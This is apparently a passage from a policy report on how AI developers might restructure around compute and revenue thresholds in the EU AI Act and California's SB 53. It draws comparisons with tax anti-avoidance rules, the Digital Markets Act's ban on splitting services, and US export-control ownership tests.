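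Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019) found in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* that 517 Chinese firms avoided less tax after a general anti-avoidance rule took effect in January 2008. But China overhauled its whole corporate tax law on the same day, so the rule may not explain the drop. The rule also did not stop Chinese companies from relabelling office costs as research. A general rule does little against false entries in the accounts, because the tax authority first has to find them.

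In Poland, the tax authority had opened 222 proceedings under its rule by September 2024. Pasternak-Malicka and Dębowski compared the yearly numbers of proceedings and decisions with two measures of the corporate tax gap, the difference between the tax firms owe and the tax they pay. Only one of the four comparisons showed a relationship. The gap was smaller as a share of national income in years with more proceedings. With at most eight years of data, all four results are weak evidence. A rule that deters firms well might also lead to few proceedings, so counting them may not measure its effect.

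Authorities often exempt firms that can show real activity, and firms can then adjust to the exemption. EU countries tax parent companies on some profits of their subsidiaries in low-tax countries, unless the subsidiary has enough staff, equipment and premises. *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?* (Gschossmann and Pfrang, 2026) examines what happened after a 2006 court ruling forced countries with such taxes to add the exemption. Companies based in those countries set up a 28% larger share of their new subsidiaries in low-tax countries.

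After a 2016 directive extended both the tax and the exemption to the rest of the EU, staff costs rose in the low-tax subsidiaries of the newly affected companies, but investment did not. Staff costs and employment fell in their high-tax subsidiaries. The companies had apparently moved employees, or at least the cost of employing them, within the group. An AI law that exempted a laboratory for having its own staff and offices would probably lead companies to do the same.

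General anti-avoidance rules would also be harder to apply to AI than to tax, because the authority has to know what a reasonable firm would have done. A reasonable firm obviously wouldn't split one training run between two shell companies. But a developer that distils a small model from a large one can truthfully say that small models are cheaper to run. The distillation would then not meet the artificiality condition, so the rule would not apply, even if the small model is as dangerous as one above the threshold.

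### A ban on splitting

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) contains a narrower rule that fits AI thresholds better. The Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose large platforms connect businesses with consumers. It presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it is financially large enough and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company whose app has 60 million users could try to escape these duties by splitting it into two apps with 30 million users each.

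Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair* quotes Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the thresholds for gatekeeper status, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means. If the European Commission suspects splitting, it can demand any information it needs to find out. It can also designate the company as a gatekeeper despite the split.

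Companies have already disputed what counts as one service. Caratozzolo's *The Digital Markets Act in action* treats this question as a separate strand of the Commission's early practice. Apple argued that Safari was three different browsers on phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was large enough to be covered by the Act. The Commission counted them as one. Apple had not split anything to escape the Act, so the dispute did not test Article 13.

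The ban does not stop a company from shrinking a service. According to the European Commission, the Act covered 23 services from seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025. That year, Facebook Marketplace became the first service the Commission removed for falling below the thresholds. Meta had enforced its limits on business sellers more strictly, and the number of business users fell below 10,000. This was a change in substance, since Meta changed who used the service.

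A similar article in an AI law could forbid developers from dividing a training run, a model or a company to stay below a threshold. Suppose a developer stops training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and arranges for a partner to add the last 2 × 10^24. The ban would cover this arrangement, but not two companies that did the same things without a common plan. The authority would have to prove the plan, so the power to demand internal documents matters as much as the ban.

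Franck and Peitz propose a test for circumvention of the Digital Markets Act's duties that could also help with thresholds. The authority asks what result the rule is meant to achieve or prevent, what result the suspicious practice produces, and whether the two are equivalent. A compute threshold is meant to ensure that developers test highly capable models for systemic risk. Splitting a training run between companies produces the same model without the tests, so it would count as circumvention. Franck and Peitz concede that their approach reaches its limits when a company completely redesigns its business model, because treating that as circumvention would exceed the Commission's powers. A new, more efficient training method would raise the same difficulty.

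### Counting the whole group

Thresholds based on company size need a rule about whose size counts. California's SB 53 adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, which the text in AGORA defines as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. The definition doesn't specify what percentage of shares amounts to control. South Korea's tests for small firms also covered the firm's parent and affiliates.

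American export law has tried a simpler test based on ownership. The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that the restrictions used to cover only the listed organisation and parts of it that were not legally separate, such as branch offices. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary and order through it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the restrictions to any entity at least 50% owned by one or more listed ones, so two listed companies with 25% each are enough. According to Thompson Coburn (2025), an exporter that cannot determine the exact shares has to apply the strictest licence requirements.

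The rule was in force for only six weeks, too short a time to show whether listed companies would reduce their stakes to 49%, the obvious way around a 50% test. On 10 November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year, and in exchange China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to the National Law Review. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, so the older standard applies for now.

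Suppose a technology company with $5 billion in yearly revenue spins out its AI laboratory. The laboratory earns $50 million a year, spends $1.2 billion from its parent, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The terms of the separation determine whether California counts it as a large developer. The table also applies a 50% ownership test and the $1 billion research spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan offered as an illustration.

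| Arrangement | SB 53's control test | 50% ownership test | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent owns all the shares | Large | Large | Large |
| Parent owns 49% and appoints most of the board | Large | Not large | Large |
| Parent owns 60%, but the founders hold most of the votes | Probably not large | Large | Large |
| Parent owns nothing and lends the money | Probably not large | Not large | Large |
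| Parent owns nothing and provides the computing free | Probably not large | Not large | Large only if the test counts resources from others |

California could argue that a parent controls the laboratory in practice if it can cut off the laboratory's money, but the statute doesn't settle this. The label on the money also matters, because a research fee counts as revenue and a loan or a purchase of non-voting shares doesn't. If the parent pays the $1.2 billion as a research fee, the laboratory goes above the $500 million limit the following year.

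As a frontier developer, the laboratory would still have to publish a basic report on each new model it releases, report critical safety incidents (usually within 15 days), and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model.

Revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory's resources. *More on SB 53* points out that the test counts company-wide revenue, not just AI revenue. A retailer that trained one frontier model could therefore count as a large developer while a much better equipped start-up did not. A spending test deals better with the spin-out, provided it includes what others spend on the laboratory's behalf, as the European Commission's method for counting training compute already does.

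Nobody appears to have spun out a laboratory to escape SB 53, but AI laboratories commonly get money from companies that don't control them. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, all without owning a majority.

### A threshold that the authority can override

The EU AI Act's compute threshold works as a presumption that either side can challenge, similar to the presumption of employment for platform workers. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the provider can later ask the Commission to reassess.

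Prighter's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, test results and the number of users. A recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces calls for an overall assessment, and the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a distilled model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train but performs like its much larger teacher. Such assessments depend on reliable tests, and a firm that runs its own capability tests can distort the results.

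There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold, or that a provider has rebutted the presumption above it. The Digital Markets Act has similar provisions, and both the Commission and companies have used them. The Commission accepted arguments that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing should not be designated, but rejected ByteDance's arguments about TikTok. In April 2024, after an investigation of almost eight months, it designated Apple's tablet operating system even though it was below the user threshold.

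Apple's designation took eight months, longer than GPT-4.5 lasted in OpenAI's service for software developers. A designation that slow could come after an AI company has moved on to another model.

Discretion of this kind would change the result for relatively few firms, if banks are a guide. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, has a research definition of "community bank" based on a bank's activities and location as well as its size. According to Labonte and Perkins, the definition included 284 banks above its size limit of $1.74 billion at the end of 2020 and excluded 52 below it. Together these were about 7% of American banks, and size alone would have classified the other 93% the same way. But the research definition imposes no duties, so banks had no reason to stay on one side of the limit. Where firms do have a reason, size alone would misclassify more of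 them.

Because the Commission has discretion, a developer cannot be sure that a model below 10^25 FLOP will stay outside the category. But the extra duties begin only once the Commission designates the model, so the developer risks future costs, not a fine for having misjudged Annex XIII.

### Who can change the number

A compute threshold goes out of date quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. The EU adopted its threshold in June 2024, 30 months ago, so at that rate a developer could now match the model that then took 10^25 FLOP with about

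10^25 ÷ 2^(30/9) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

To keep covering models of the same ability, the EU would have to cut its threshold to a tenth. But to keep covering only the frontier, it would have to raise the threshold to about 3 × 10^26, because the compute used for the largest models grew at least fourfold a year over the period the article covers, which is a factor of 32 over 30 months (4^2.5). These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 300, so the legislature has to decide what the threshold is for before any procedure for updating it can work.

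California's SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the law's definition focused on models at the frontier. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and said that addressing those risks might require another law.

The procedures also differ in speed. The European Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and the legislature must then pass a bill. An earlier draft of the California law would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the legislature removed that power and raised the revenue limit from $100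 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

No government appears to have changed a compute threshold after it took effect. The EU threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission has had the power to amend it throughout. But if regulators lowered thresholds quickly, a developer that had spent months planning a training run at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could become subject to the rules before the run ended. A fixed notice period would avoid this, but it would also give developers time to finish models under the old threshold.

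### When escaping costs more than complying

None of these rules deters a firm that expects to get away with ignoring them. For a provider of general-purpose models, the maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Escape is cheaper than compliance if

p × fine < cost of compliance

where p is the chance that the Commission detects the breach and its decision survives in court. The table assumes that compliance costs every developer €5 million a year. That figure is invented, because no reliable estimate exists. The last two columns give the value of p at which a developer would be indifferent.

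| Yearly turnover | Maximum fine | p needed if the fine is the maximum | p needed if the fine is a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 33% | Not even 100% is enough |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 8.3% | 83% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 0.33% | 3.3% |

If the Commission detects one breach in five and wins half of its cases, the chance of a fine, p, is 10%. The middle developer then expects to lose €6 million by escaping the rules, so it does better to comply. The smallest expects to lose €1.5 million, so it does better to take the risk. A fine based on turnover therefore deters large companies much more than small ones. Outsiders also watch small companies' models less closely.

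The largest developers may gain more than €5 million by escaping the rules. If compliance delayed a product by a month and the delay cost €300 million, the company with €50 billion in turnover would need to expect a p of about 20% for the expected fine to match that cost. Avoision also lowers p, because the Commission can fine providers only for intentional or negligent breaches, and a plausible legal opinion makes intent and negligence harder to prove.

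California's cap of $1 million per violation is too low for this to work. If complying cost $5 million, a developer sure of being caught would lose money by breaking the law only if the state found more than five violations. The law does more to improve detection. It gives employees a way to report problems to the Attorney General, and it requires developers that redact their published documents to keep the originals for five years. But the legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have helped more.

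Raising p, the probability that a firm is penalized, is usually cheaper than raising the fine. Cowx and Kerr's result about the burden of proof suggests that one way to raise it is to make the firm show that its arrangement had a genuine purpose. The authority then loses fewer cases for lack of evidence.

### The cost to honest firms

Even firms that aren't trying to avoid tax have to work out what a vague rule means. Pasternak-Malicka and Dębowski warn that Poland's rule against tax avoidance is imprecise, which can create traps for taxpayers and raise their compliance costs. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the first version in 2004, a little over a year after it took effect, because it was badly drafted and undermined people's trust in the law. Since 2019 the rule has also applied to tax benefits of less than 100,000 złoty. The Supreme Audit Office criticised this change, saying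 the rule was meant for the largest taxpayers.

The burden of anti-avoidance rules can reduce investment. In *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, Cowx and Kerr studied general anti-avoidance rules and two narrower kinds, on interest deductions and on the prices that companies in a group charge each other. Each kind reduced the growth of foreign investment into the country that adopted it by between 7.4 and 13.1 percentage points. The reduction remained when they excluded investment that merely passes through a country, so it was not limited to paper transactions.

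Ownership tests shift the work of investigation to others, though they look more precise. The suspended American rule required honest exporters to trace who owned their customers, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls an "eye-popping" obligation. The rule's history also supports the complaint that governments enforce such powers arbitrarily, because a subsidiary's ability to buy American goods depended on negotiations unrelated to it. Washington suspended the rule as part of a trade deal, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension of that suspension to the same truce.

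These are good reasons to limit an authority's discretion, but they do not show that fixed numbers are better. Fixed thresholds also hurt honest firms, because a developer that complies loses business to a competitor that restructures around the threshold. Poland has some ways to reduce the uncertainty. Its tax authority can ask an expert council whether the rule should apply to a case, and a firm can ask in advance for an opinion that protects it from the rule. A firm that voluntarily reverses an arrangement pays at most half the extra penalty.

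Advance opinions would suit frontier AI well, because an agency supervising five to ten large developers could review each major training run or corporate reorganisation before it began. The developer would describe the models it planned to reuse, its partners and the source of the money. As in Poland, a developer would lose the opinion's protection if it carried out a plan different from the one it had described.
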